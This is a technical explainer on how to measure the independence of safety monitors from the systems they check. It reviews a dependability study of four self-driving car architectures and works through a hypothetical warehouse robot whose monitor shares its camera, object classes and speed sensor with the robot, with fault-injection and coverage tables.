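Finding no correlation in a small test proves little. An estimate of exactly zero from 100 occasions is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.2, and at low failure rates even a correlation of 0.01 can account for nearly all of the risk.

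A small test can support a modest claim about coverage. If a monitor catches all 29 failures in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 90%, since a monitor with lower coverage would pass less than 5% of the time. Showing 99% coverage takes 299 failures without a miss. The failures have to be a random sample of the monitored system's actual failures. Injected faults don't qualify, because the tester chose them.

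### Four architectures for motorway driving

Because common-cause failures are so hard to measure, designers often assume a figure for them and calculate from there. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, did this for four designs of a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision:

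- **Triple redundancy:** three channels each do the whole driving task, and two voters choose the majority's answer.
- **Channel-wise checking:** one monitor checks both the main driving system and a fallback system.
- **Layer-wise checking:** the main system and the fallback each have their own checker.
- **AD-EYE:** a monitor sets limits for the main system, and an unchecked fallback takes over if the main system exceeds them.

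In the baseline, each complex component, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails once in 100,000 hours, and each simple component, such as a voter, fails once in a million hours. Common causes that affect two or more complex components at once account for 12.5% of the complex components' failures. A failed complex component produces wrong output 30% of the time and otherwise produces no output. If a design can't find a safe course of action, the car attempts a stored emergency stop, which works 85% of the time.

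Over 35,000 hours, layer-wise checking was the safest overall, followed by channel-wise checking and then AD-EYE. Triple redundancy's rank depended on how often its healthy channels disagreed, because without a majority the car has to attempt the emergency stop. When they disagreed once in a million hours, triple redundancy ranked above AD-EYE. It started out safer than channel-wise checking but later fell behind it. With disagreements once in 100,000 hours, it was less safe than AD-EYE, and with one in 10,000 hours it was the least safe of all.

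The ranking changes in the very long run. The model has no repairs, so every car eventually either stops safely or ends in an unsafe state. AD-EYE had the highest chance of ending safely, with channel-wise checking second. Layer-wise checking did only about as well as triple redundancy with rare disagreements, because a car that keeps driving after one failure is still on the road when the next one happens.

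Drago and colleagues then varied the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures due to common causes | 5% to 20% | The final chance of ending safely hardly changed. Time to failure rose with the share, but the designs stayed in the same order. |
| Share of failures that produce wrong output | 10% to 50% | Unsafe endings became more common, most of all with layer-wise checking. AD-EYE and channel-wise checking changed little. |
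| Success rate of the emergency stop | 75% to 95% | Safe endings became more common, mainly with AD-EYE and channel-wise checking. Time to failure did not change. |

(The paper's list of parameters implies 20% as the highest common-cause share, but its discussion of the results implies 15%.)

Cars last longer in the model when more failures have a common cause because of how it divides up the failure rate. Suppose three components each fail at a rate λ, and a share c of that rate comes from common causes. Separate failures then occur at a rate of 3λ(1 − c) and shared ones at λc. Raising c from 5% to 20% lowers the total failure rate from 2.9λ to 2.6λ, so the first failure comes later on average but is more likely to affect several components.

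### What the model assumes in advance

In this model, simple components are exempt from common-cause failures and can fail only by going silent. Each design has two identical voters or selectors, so the model rules out a design error that makes both choose the wrong command. Ariane 5's two identical inertial units failed together because of a shared design error. Drago and colleagues justify the exemption by arguing that engineers can fully verify simple components, but verification doesn't help if the requirement is wrong.

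All four designs also have the same common-cause share, 12.5%. In the channel-wise design, the monitor checks planned movements against its own model of the surroundings. If it used the main system's camera and world model instead, the analysis would give the same result as long as the share stayed at 12.5%. The study therefore compares how designs respond to failures, but it can't show how much protection a separate sensor or model adds.

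Drago and colleagues based their parameters on preliminary estimates and on guidelines agreed with an industry working group, so the 12.5% is not a measurement. In Cao and colleagues' road data, the LiDAR detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12.5%, because Cao and colleagues counted momentary misses, while in Drago and colleagues' model a failed component never recovers. But the gap suggests that a range of 5% to 20% may be much too low for mistakes in perception.

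Drago and colleagues say that their results show relative trends and have not been validated against real systems. The trends are useful for deciding whether a car should stop after its first failure or drive on, but they are not evidence that a particular monitor is independent.

### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries pallets, and its safety monitor applies the brakes if it detects an object within the robot's stopping distance. The monitor runs on its own processor and uses a neural network that another company trained. But it gets its images from the robot's camera, and it uses the same four object classes as the robot's own network: person, forklift, pallet and shelf. When the engineers trace the monitor's inputs, they find that it also uses the robot's wheel-speed sensor and battery.

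The tests inject one fault at a time, with a dummy in the robot's path unless the table lists another obstacle. The tests in the first two rows cover parts that are supposed to be separate.

| Source | Fault injected | Expected response of the robot's software | Expected response of the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Overload the robot's processor | Sends no new commands, so the robot rolls on | Detects the dummy and brakes | Separate |
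| Neural network | Make the robot's network ignore people | Drives on | Detects the dummy and brakes | Separate for this fault only |
| Camera | Repeat an old image of an empty aisle | Drives on | Detects nothing | Shared |
| Camera mount | Tilt the camera downwards | Overestimates the distance and brakes late | Makes the same error | Shared |
| Object classes | Lay a ladder across the aisle | Has no class for it and drives on | Has no class for it and does not brake | Shared |
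| Wheel-speed sensor | Report half the true speed | Brakes late | Calculates a quarter of the true braking distance and brakes late | Shared |
| Battery | Cut the power | Shuts down | Shuts down, and spring-loaded brakes close | Shared but safe |

A shared source isn't always a problem. If the battery fails, both components fail with it, but the robot stops because its brakes need power to stay open.

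The monitor's neural network needs a further test. Making the robot's network ignore people doesn't affect the monitor's network, so this fault can't reveal scenes that both networks tend to get wrong. The engineers have to collect recordings in which the robot's software failed without an injected fault, and run the monitor on them. Suppose they collect 100 of these recordings, with the following invented results.

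| Cause of the robot's failure | Failures | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, mount or wheel-speed sensor | 10 | 0 |
| Object missing from the classes | 10 | 0 |
| Mistake by the robot's network | 80 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

The monitor caught 48% of the robot's failures. Of the 52 it missed, 32 were mistakes by the robot's network, even though the monitor has a separate network from another company. Giving the monitor its own camera would raise coverage by at most 10 percentage points, although the shared camera is the most obvious flaw in the design.

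A safety-rated laser scanner could help with all three groups, because it doesn't use the camera, the classes or either network. The engineers would still have to repeat the tests after installing it, because the length of its safety zone might depend on the robot's wheel-speed sensor.
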